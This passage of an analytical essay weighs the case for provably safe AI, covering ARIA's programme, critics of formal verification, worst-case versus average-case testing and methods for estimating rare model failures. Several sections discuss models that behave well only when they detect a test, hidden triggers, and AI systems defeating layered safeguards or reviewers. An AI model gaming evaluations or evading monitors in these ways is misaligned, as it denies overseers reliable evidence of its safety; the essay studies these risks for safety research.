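Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest claim, in two versions. Their abstract calls proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. This is nearly true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. Elsewhere they call their approach "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk. That is a much bigger claim, since people might survive through partial measures without any guarantee. To support it, they would need to show that all the alternatives would probably fail, but their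 argument shows only that unproved systems could fail.

They also appeal to the stakes. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, and they ask whether human survival is worth spending $1 trillion or $50 trillion. One analysis they cite put that year's spending on AI safety below $150 million. This is a reason to spend far more on safety in general, but it favours proofs in particular only if they have a large enough chance of working. How large a chance is enough depends on a funder's attitude to long shots.

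Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious. They write that their approach "may be necessary" and want it in a portfolio with cheaper methods such as evaluations, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. They expect partial successes, such as verified remote off-switches for AI hardware, to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. Their view implies that the field deserves much more money than it gets, though not necessarily the largest share.

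Bengio became the ARIA programme's scientific director in August 2024. In *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), ARIA said it appointed him because its gatekeeper fit his research agenda, which seeks high-assurance guarantees that an AI won't take harmful actions. Bengio explains in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that he pursues this agenda because he fears an AI that is confidently wrong about the harm its actions could do. He wants a solution before AI reaches human level because he expects economic and military pressure to keep driving development.

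His method requires less than a full proof. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers estimating, while the system runs, a bound on the probability that it will violate a safety specification in its current context. An online post about the work, with the same title, describes the goal as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

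Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* who now directs ARIA's programme, makes a narrower argument. She thinks present evidence justifies serious investment in the field, without claiming that it will certainly succeed or address every risk from AI. She has in mind systems that are too dangerous for today's safety methods but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. She sees guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain such systems and still get useful work from them, whatever their goals. She expects it to suit well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots.

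Under Ammann, ARIA has also changed its bet. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Because AI was advancing faster than expected, ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for modelling and verification. The new plan relies less on rivals trusting each other's proofs and more on AI producing proofs quickly enough to secure software and infrastructure that people already use.

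## The case for treating it as marginal

Researchers who rank provable safety low usually accept that proofs work. But they point out that a proof concerns symbols, so it applies to the physical world only through a model and a specification, which are harder to get right than the proof. Engineers have long had good reasons to build such models for dangerous machines, yet they have not produced the guarantees that supporters describe. The guarantees that look feasible cover narrow systems, but the worst dangers come from AI that can act almost anywhere. The sceptics conclude that an additional grant or researcher would do more good in empirical work on current models.

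Two critics made most of this case in 2024. In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) drew on his experience maintaining Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. Andrew Dickson wrote a longer critique of the plans of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. Both critics want people to keep using formal verification but object to claims about how much it can do for AI safety.

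### What the proof leaves out

Dickson's main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design against every permitted input. The check ruled out certain design errors, but it did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the descent itself. Dickson cites a historical failure rate of about 50% for Mars missions and an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

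Supporters of guaranteed safe AI answer that this is why they want a world model. Hatfield-Dodds replies that someone must still show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Moving a problem can still make it easier. The proof about the water tank reduced a question about every possible inflow to a short list of assumptions about sensors, valves and timing, which an engineer can test one at a time. Ammann adds that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. The objection is strongest where the model would be as hard to check as the AI system itself. Hatfield-Dodds's example is a biology laboratory, where he doubts that anyone could block unsafe work without also blocking legitimate research.

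He also calls the weights of a neural network "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree with him about large models, which is why they want proofs about a model of the world or about an AI system's outputs. The objection therefore applies mainly to proofs about the network itself, including those about the trained controller in ARIA's first plan.

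### The argument from missing precedents

Dickson's most distinctive argument is that if safety proofs for physical systems were remotely practical, several real examples would come to mind at once. Such proofs would be valuable even if AI posed no new danger, yet existing DNA synthesisers come with no proof that they cannot make smallpox, nor drones with proof that they cannot crash. He knows of no such proof for any engineered system in the physical world, so he thinks they are probably impractical. Self-driving cars are his strongest case, because lives are at stake and companies have invested heavily. Their engineers use formal methods on parts of the system, but no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash.

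The absence of examples is evidence against practical proofs only to the extent that one would have expected to see some by now. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that such proofs are practical. If practical proofs would have had a 90% chance of appearing by now, their absence lowers the estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 30%, because few people had tried, the estimate falls to about 41%. A reply to Dickson therefore has to explain why proofs might not have appeared even if they are practical.

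Ammann disputes the lack of precedent, citing existing uses in passenger aviation and railways and pointing to seL4, a fully verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system). She also says Dickson offers a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates. A guarantee can be a proved bound on a probability, or it can cover only the next few moments while a backup controller is ready to take over. Dickson argues against a proof of zero failures, which is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro promised than to what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. But seL4 shows only that software can be verified, which Dickson doesn't dispute.

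Omohundro attributes the absence of such proofs to a lack of demand. Testing is usually good enough against accidents, and developers can fix errors that appear later. Chip designers use formal methods more often because a faulty chip is expensive to correct. On his account, proofs become necessary when attackers search for rare flaws, and highly skilled attackers have been scarce. Incentives may also explain why the synthesiser has no proof. A proof that it can't make smallpox would be worth a great deal to society, but the buyer would pay for it while everyone else got most of the benefit. Dickson's premise that such proofs have "tremendous financial" value is therefore doubtful for the example he relies on most.

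The two sides also mean different things by a safe DNA synthesiser. Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring a proof that a DNA sequence is safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant a machine that provably refuses any sequence a biosafety board hasn't approved. They did ask for designs "provably safe for humans" in their 2023 paper, so the criticism of that passage is fair. The proof for the narrower machine would cover digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, with no need to model the human body. That is much closer to what engineers have already verified, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe.

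### Whether cheaper AI labour changes the inference

Projects such as seL4 took a great deal of skilled labour, and Ammann expects AI to do much of this work in future. She cites a rise in AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, from 26% to 63% in one year. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that success in automatically verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write verified code, they succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

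These results weaken Dickson's inference where labour was the obstacle, mainly in software. Verified programs are scarce because writing proofs by hand took so much labour, so their scarcity tells us little about how much effort proofs will take when AI systems write them.

For drones and synthesisers that must be safe in the open world, the results matter less. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but he thinks the main obstacles come earlier, in modelling and specification. He estimates that experts have spent millions of hours on these problems over several decades. Artificial general intelligence would at first only match human experts, so he doubts that even several orders of magnitude more expert-level workers would bring a breakthrough soon. He expects the necessary help to arrive only with superintelligence, which would be too late.

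That last step is weaker than the rest, because past progress is a poor guide to what a thousandfold increase in expert labour would do. But labour can't replace measurements that nobody has taken. Ammann also wants people to be able to audit the formal models that AI helps to write, so the time people need to read a model could limit progress even if drafting it took no time. The lack of precedents is weak evidence against verified software, but fairly strong evidence against proofs that a device will harm nobody in an open environment.

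One wager may provide a small test. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in a project list also called *Provably Safe AI*, proposed designing a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it would fail. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, no design has such a proof or fewer than three working copies exist. If the locks exist, experts may study the design and try to pick them until the end of 2027.

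Ignoring the possibility of a draw, the stakes favour Hatfield-Dodds if he is more than about 91% sure of winning, and his opponent if the lock has more than about a 9% chance of succeeding, so both could expect it to fail. Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody attempts the lock, so his victory might reflect a lack of interest more than a limit on what proofs can do.

### Feasible in one place, important in another

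Hatfield-Dodds also objects that supporters use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, while saying it is important because powerful general AI needs rigorous guarantees. He acknowledges that different people often make the two claims, but anyone who combines them will overestimate the field.

The six-term product shows how large the error can be. Suppose a guarantee for industrial valves has a 50% chance of success and covers 0.1% of the risk, while one for a general assistant has a 0.1% chance of success and covers 50%. Multiplying chance by coverage gives 0.05% of the total risk in each case. Someone who multiplies the chance for the valves by the coverage for the assistant gets 25%, which is 500 times too high.

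Ammann avoids this mistake by limiting her claim to well-understood domains. She argues that many narrow guarantees, especially for critical infrastructure, could add up to substantial protection. But she also wants the approach to contain AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A researcher who had studied program synthesis and broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked her how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the answer was to use such AI only on tasks with formally checkable answers, he wanted an estimate of how much valuable work those tasks include.

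Hatfield-Dodds also doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so some uses of learned systems would remain, along with their risks. He thinks restricting AI to producing tools would be unstable. Anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

Omohundro answers that a proof requirement is meant for this situation, because an AI system's output would take effect only if it came with a valid proof. That works on devices that demand a proof, but the person with the loop can use a robot that doesn't, so Omohundro's answer depends on the whole economy adopting the requirement. Another researcher in the debate thought that applying it to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly make AI systems hopelessly uncompetitive, even after a huge effort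 to improve verification.

### What the money would do elsewhere

These objections make provable safety marginal only if other work is better. Among funders, Open Philanthropy came closest to judging that it is, when its staff favoured experiments on existing models. Researchers learn fairly soon from such experiments whether an idea works, whereas a flaw in a world model may stay hidden until someone relies on the model.

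The sceptics say much less about how well the alternatives would perform. Dickson tells readers to keep searching "beyond formal verification" without naming a method or estimating its chances. Hatfield-Dodds wants to extend current techniques and combine empirical work with formal verification, using whatever works in practice. Neither answers the supporters' claim that tests may not work on an AI system more capable than its testers. If the supporters are right, empirical work could produce many more results per dollar and still not prevent the worst outcomes.

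A sceptic can reasonably answer that even a partial empirical method may reduce risk today, while a dollar spent pursuing a guarantee that is never achieved reduces none. The comparison then depends on how likely each approach is to fail, and these critics have not estimated either likelihood in detail.

### The ranking in between

Hatfield-Dodds declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims, but he strongly supports the research as part of a diverse portfolio. In his talk, he said he was broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, so long as people don't treat it as a substitute for other safety work. Dickson would also continue to verify the code that runs power plants and water treatment works. Two of the field's best-known critics therefore rank verification in the middle. They expect full guarantees about the world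 to fail, but they still support verifying components.

An essay from October 2025, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, gives reasons for funding verified components. It accepts that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification matches the world. A system with verified parts is still "swiss cheese", meaning that each layer of defence has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up. The essay nevertheless supports hardening widely used infrastructure such as SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. It quotes a researcher whose plans depend heavily on SSH being secure and who works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. The author hopes that AI help with proofs will make such projects much faster than earlier efforts to verify secure web connections.

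People who rank it this way can make the same grant decisions as an enthusiast or a committed sceptic. The invented figures below show how much good each person expects $1 million to do, on an arbitrary scale.

| Grant | Enthusiast | Middle ranking | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a remote-login program | 12 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Build a world model for a general AI assistant | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The enthusiast values the login program highly, partly because it would develop tools for the larger goal, while the person in the middle values it only for itself. If a funder's other options yield 1 unit per $1 million, both would fund it. When all the applications are for components like this one, they make the same decisions, although the enthusiast expects six times as much good from each grant.

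If the other options yield 3 units, the person in the middle rejects both grants, as the sceptic does. The same can happen when a funder's remit is narrow. Hatfield-Dodds thinks better software security would be valuable and can be part of an AI safety agenda, but he doesn't really regard it as one in itself. Someone who shares his view could fund a verified login program from a cybersecurity budget but not from an AI safety budget. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity makes this more likely, since much of what the programme now funds appeals to people who never believed in its original goal.

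## Whether safety needs worst-case or average-case assurance

Supporters of provable safety argue that tests may fail on an AI system more capable than its testers, and sceptics have mostly left this claim unanswered. How much it matters depends on how safe the system has to be. If people can tolerate a low rate of failure, they can estimate the rate by sampling, and a proof adds little. If one failure could do irreversible damage, they also need to know about situations they haven't sampled.

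### The two claims in symbols

Let X be a class of situations that a system might meet, and let h(x) be the probability that it causes harm in situation x. A worst-case claim has the form

h(x) ≤ p for every x in X

and with p = 0 it means that no input in the class causes harm. An average-case claim also needs a distribution D, which states how often each situation comes up. It limits the expected rate of harm:

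E[h(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

The worst-case claim implies the average-case one, with ε = p, for any distribution over X. In the other direction, if situation x comes up with probability D(x), the average-case claim guarantees only that h(x) ≤ ε/D(x), and this bound is vacuous once D(x) is smaller than ε. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so almost all of them are far too rare for an average to constrain.

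An average can also mislead when conditions change. If the rate of harm in testing is ε, and no situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, the rate of harm in use is at most kε. A new group of customers might mean a k of 10. An attacker who finds a dangerous prompt that normally turns up once in a billion prompts, and sends nothing else, raises k to a billion. Deployment can also change conditions by itself. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. An average can therefore satisfy someone who expects k to stay small, but not someone who expects a capable adversary.

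### What clean tests can support

Suppose testers run n independent trials drawn from the distribution D and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the testers can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is approximately −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is at most about 1%, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

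Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so the record rules out that rate with only 63% confidence.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on what people want to rule out. The table assumes they will use a system a billion times.

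| Requirement over a billion uses | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 failures expected | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| At most 1 failure expected | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| At most a 5% chance of any failure | About 1 in 20 billion | About 58 billion |

In the last row, testers need 58 times as many trials as there will be uses, and this ratio is the same for any large deployment. Plain sampling therefore can't show that a widely used system will probably never fail, only that failures will be few, which is enough if people can repair the damage.

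### A system that can tell tests from use

The 3/n rule assumes that trials resemble real use and that each one adds separate evidence. Both assumptions fail if the system can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behaves well only when it detects a test. All n results then depend on whether the system has detected the test, so 3 million clean trials may provide no more evidence than one.

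For example, an evaluator might start with an 80% chance that a system is safe, a 15% chance that it is careless and fails often enough for tests to catch it, and a 5% chance that it behaves well only in tests. After millions of trials without a failure, she could rule out the careless case. A safe system and a deceptive one would both pass every trial, so the results can't distinguish between them. The chance of deception would rise slightly, from 5% to 5/85, or about 6%.

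Tests still have some value if a system sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a system fails only when it believes the situation is real, and it recognises a test with probability r. Its failure rate in tests is then 1 − r times its rate in use, so n trials without a failure support a failure rate in use of at most 3/(n(1 − r)). If r is 99%, supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes 300 million such trials, and if r is 100%, no number of trials is enough.

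An evaluator has to measure both how often a model recognises tests (r) and how recognition changes its behaviour, because a model may recognise nearly every test and behave no differently. One way to measure the change is to add or remove the cues that give a test away, but this works only for cues the evaluator knows about.

Tests can also miss a failure that involves no deception by the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model could contain a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect without already knowing it. A proof that covers every input would cover the trigger too, provided its specification excluded the resulting harm.

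### Reasons to assume the worst

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution was not enough, because a powerful system that failed on a new kind of input might quickly cause irreversible damage. He thought the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built by ordinary machine learning might be impossible. But he mainly wanted to exclude malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, rather than all errors. He was more optimistic about this much smaller class.

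One technique Christiano considered is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. He objected to relying on it because the search always stops somewhere. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A team that searches for a year, or about 2²⁵ seconds, finds about 25 failures. If users then put the system through a thousand times as much activity, they find about ten more. Verification has no such stopping point, but it needs a specification, which Christiano thought might rule it out. He suggested that a slow, trusted model of a human overseer could serve as the specification for a fast one. In the discussion, one researcher expected worst-case guarantees to take orders of magnitude more queries than training did. The reply was that the extra computation might be small if the property was easy to satisfy and the system's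 main task was hard.

In 2021 Buck Shlegeris distinguished several reasons for worst-case thinking that he believed people, himself included, often confuse. The most demanding applies when something is optimising against you. An unaligned AI proposing plans to ten clever reviewers will pick one whose flaw they miss, even if few possible plans are dangerous. Training, by contrast, may produce a bad system by chance but doesn't select for one. If half the systems that training might produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half.

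Whether safety needs worst-case or average-case assurance affects how valuable proofs are. Someone who expects AI systems to look for gaps in their overseers' checks has good reason to want worst-case assurance about what those systems can do. An average may be the right measure for people who worry only that training might go wrong, because they need to know how often that happens.

Shlegeris also gave a reason for worst-case research that doesn't depend on expecting the worst. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises fastest in the middle. Its slope at a success probability of s is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. A fixed amount of progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in the middle as at either end. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should focus on scenarios worse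 than she expects, and someone who thinks it nearly certain should focus on better ones. So a funder who expects ordinary methods to succeed could still pay for worst-case research, and a deep pessimist could reasonably decline to.

A researcher who had written his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions replied that most of them make the problem impossible. He expected that nobody could make language models fully robust to attack with the techniques then available. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that researchers had found even systems like AlphaZero, which plays board games at a superhuman level, to be highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Many people had assumed that robustness would improve with capability. Supporters of proofs can cite this finding as evidence that capability doesn't bring worst-case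 safety. Sceptics can cite it as evidence that a worst-case requirement is unachievable for a neural network and would have to be applied to something simpler, such as a monitor on its outputs.

### When failures are rare and recoverable

The reply to Christiano's argument starts from a distinction that is largely his own, as Daniel Ziegler explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, 2022). The aim is good average performance in a low-stakes setting, where no single action is catastrophic, and avoiding worst-case failures in a high-stakes setting, where a single action can be. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposed adversarial training for the high-stakes setting.

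When stakes are low, a different kind of assurance is possible because developers can keep correcting the system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this to debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. The safety case accepts that a small proportion of outputs will be bad but sets an upper bound on the error rate, which developers can maintain during deployment by continuing to train. This might be enough where a few mistakes are tolerable, such as flaws in a research summary that can be corrected the next day, but not where a mistake is irreversible, such as letting someone steal a copy of a model's parameters. The argument therefore depends on how many dangerous uses of AI can tolerate a few mistakes.

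Layers of protection extend the argument to more serious harms. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one attack in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If these failures are independent, one attack in a million gets a dangerous answer through. Testers could support each component's figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, while testing the combination directly would take 3 million.

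The benefit of combining layers depends on their failures being independent. If the filter misses a tenth of the harmful answers that get past the model, because both were trained on similar data, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. An attacker who can try many inputs will look for those that defeat both layers, and an AI system that understands the filter could do the same. Layers therefore protect better against accidents than against a capable opponent. Requiring proofs for some outputs could add a layer whose failures would probably have different causes from a filter's.

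### Estimates between testing and proof

Several groups are trying to estimate failure rates too low to measure by plain sampling. None offers a proof, but their results bear on the size of the gap between average-case and worst-case assurance.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much harmful behavior a test of one answer per request can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 random samples was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare false positives would add to the count over 10,000 samples, so the true rise may be smaller.

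They then used importance sampling to estimate the same rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. If the altered model is 1,000 times likelier than the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The results matched those of plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, 500 ordinary samples with no failures would support only an upper bound of 0.6%. But Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which can't confirm rates much below one in 10,000. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

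In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how the probability of an unwanted behaviour varied between test queries, including queries the model usually refused. They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so a small test can forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment is to produce the behaviour.

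In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a given behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although nobody had seen it in testing.

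Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so it addresses the scale of deployment but not a large k or evaluation awareness.

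The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano has worked on these questions, wants to estimate the probability of a failure without anyone having to find one. It is trying to build heuristic arguments, which predict a system's behaviour from its structure by presuming that its parts are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates the idea with SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so a search would suggest that the output never occurs. Treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

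To estimate how likely a language model is to produce a given token, Wu and Hilton ran it on n random inputs and recorded the numbers inside the network just before it picks a token. They split each record into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part, as though the parts were independent. This turned n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 runs give about 4 billion combinations. The estimated probability is the share of combinations that would produce the token.

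Wu and Hilton tested their recombination method on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Recombination beat plain sampling, but importance sampling beat both. Wu and Hilton remain interested in recombination because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the failure, and a deceptive system might make such inputs very hard to find. They suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some small probability, so that an estimator could detect a catastrophic response without anyone finding the input that causes it. This would require defining catastrophe so strictly that the model could never meet the definition by accident.

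The choice between such estimators depends on how harmful overestimates and underestimates are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million chance can be six successive one-in-ten chances. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as roughly equally bad, this estimator did better than Wu and Hilton's recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates were treated as much worse, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but neither gives a proved upper bound.

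ARC's latest result covers networks much simpler than language models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Its method approximates how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, starting with the average and spread and adding finer corrections, rather than running inputs through the network. Using as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million with an error below 30%. That many ordinary samples would almost always contain no such event.

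These untrained networks had four hidden layers. With eight, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues expect that analysing networks that are trained or chosen by an adversary will require information about how training or selection produced them. This limitation is important for safety because a presumption of independence misses structure such as a hidden trigger. The UK AI Security Institute helped fund the work, so at least one public body is funding this middle ground alongside ARIA's programme.

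Changing the training objective is another option. Ordinary training maximises a system's average score across its training environments. A common failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a goal that fits most of its training and pursues it where it no longer fits. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) compares ordinary training with training that minimises the largest regret, the gap between the best possible score in an environment and the system's own. An environment that makes up one ten-thousandth of the training mix barely affects the average score, but it can determine the largest regret. With idealised training, only the regret method is guaranteed to resist goal misgeneralisation. In experiments, it was more robust than ordinary training but still failed sometimes.

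### Whether ordinary alignment methods will hold

If developers can keep making more capable models do what people intend, rare failures will mostly be accidents, and layered safeguards and risk estimates may be enough. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA lists as an open question whether to assume that "frontier models remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Her programme doesn't have to trust the AI agents that write its proofs, but how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. It is therefore monitoring whether alignment methods keep working after large advances in capability or a change in how developers build AI.

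The need for guarantees and the chance of producing them both depend on whether models stay steerable, which complicates estimates of the field's value. If models stay steerable, AI can do much of the work on guarantees, but people need the guarantees less. Suppose there is a 70% chance of this, and that the chance that safety then needs a guarantee is 20% and the chance of producing one is 50%. If models don't stay steerable, those chances are 90% and 10%. The chance that a guarantee is both needed and produced is then 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.10. Multiplying the overall chance of need (41%) by the overall chance of success (38%) gives about 0.16, which is 60% too high.

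Christiano has argued that researchers can almost certainly study in the laboratory how AI systems learn to exploit flaws in their rewards. If deceptive alignment is a real problem, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that they can study it there too. So someone can think worst-case performance is essential and still expect experiments to contribute a great deal to it.

Supporters of proofs should rank them lower if independent teams hid triggers in large trained models and an estimator like ARC's found the resulting risk without being told the triggers. They should also do so if skilled attackers got past several safeguards at once no more often than they would if the safeguards failed independently, or if models behaved the same after evaluators removed every sign of a test. Those who rely on averages should rank proofs higher if a model with a long clean record caused serious harm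 in use and its developers traced the difference to the model recognising the tests. They should also do so if alignment methods repeatedly worked on one generation of models and failed on the next. Such failures would strengthen the case for guarantees most where people could still build the world model and specification without much help from the models they no longer trusted.

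## Whether catastrophic harms can be written as formal specifications

A guarantee rules out only the harms its specification describes. For the water tank, x ≤ H was the whole specification. Most of the harms people fear from advanced AI have no such obvious formula, and researchers disagree about whether preventing them requires one. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think people can prevent many catastrophes by forbidding steps that those catastrophes would require. Critics expect a capable system to find a route that nobody thought to forbid.

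### From a memory error to a loss of control

The table orders six harms by how much people have to settle before they can write a specification.

| Harm | Simple specification | What people must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error in code | The program touches only memory reserved for it | Almost nothing |
| Excess pressure in a vessel | Pressure stays below a limit | Which limit is safe |
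| Release of a listed pathogen | The machine prints nothing close to a listed sequence | Which sequences to list, and what counts as close |
| Mass casualties | The system causes at most a stated number of deaths | What counts as causing a death, and over what period |
| Manipulation | The system changes people's minds only by fair means | Which means are fair |
| Gradual loss of human control | People can always overrule the system | What it takes to be able to overrule it |

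A memory error is a read or write outside the block of memory that a program has reserved. If an access covers n bytes starting at address a, and the block covers s bytes starting at address b, then every access in every run must satisfy

b ≤ a and a + n ≤ b + s

All four quantities exist inside the computer, so engineers will rarely disagree about whether an access breaks the rule. But a program can follow the rule and still be dangerous. A login program that accepts every password can access only its own memory, and so can a hospital database that sends one patient's records to another. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware, which a formula about addresses does not cover.

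To set a pressure limit, engineers also have to judge which pressure is dangerous. Even then, a controller could stay within the limit by venting toxic gas.

### The DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser prints strands of DNA to order. Suppose L is a list of dangerous sequences and d(s, ℓ) is the number of letters that someone would have to change to turn sequence s into sequence ℓ. The simplest specification is that the machine prints s only if

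d(s, ℓ) > k for every ℓ in L

Increasing k catches more variants of each listed pathogen but also blocks more harmless relatives. A machine could follow the rule and still print an unlisted pathogen, or an equally effective variant that differs from a listed one by more than k letters. Dickson points out that a sequence can also do harm without being a pathogen, for example if someone uses gene editing to insert it into human cells.

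Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early applications of their approach. They also describe a much more ambitious machine, which would accept sequences that are good for human health and reject any that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. An AI system would verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. This condition, risk(s) ≤ ε, is shorter than the formula for a list of banned pathogens, but the risk depends on a great deal of unknown biology and on the customer. The same sequence may help one laboratory develop a vaccine and another develop a weapon, so no test of the sequence alone can separate the two uses.

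Ammann suggests a rule between these two. A virus has to get into a human cell to infect someone, so she would check every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells and look for pairs that could let it in. If a virus encodes 30 proteins and human cells carry 5,000 kinds on their surfaces, there are 150,000 pairs to check. That is a large job, but far smaller than simulating a whole body, which Dickson thought a proof would need. The rule is deliberately too strict, and Ammann accepts that it would block some useful gene therapies. But it covers only viruses that infect people, so it would not stop a crop disease.

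Omohundro's machine would print only what a biosafety board has approved. Engineers could probably build both that version and the list with current methods. Whether someone counts a DNA synthesiser as a success for provable safety therefore depends on which of the four specifications they have in mind.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

Mass casualties are harder to specify than a forbidden sequence because the formula has to separate the deaths an AI system causes from those that would have happened anyway. The comparison with doing nothing that ARIA uses can make this separation. Let N be the number of people who die if the system acts and would have lived if it had done nothing. The specification is then

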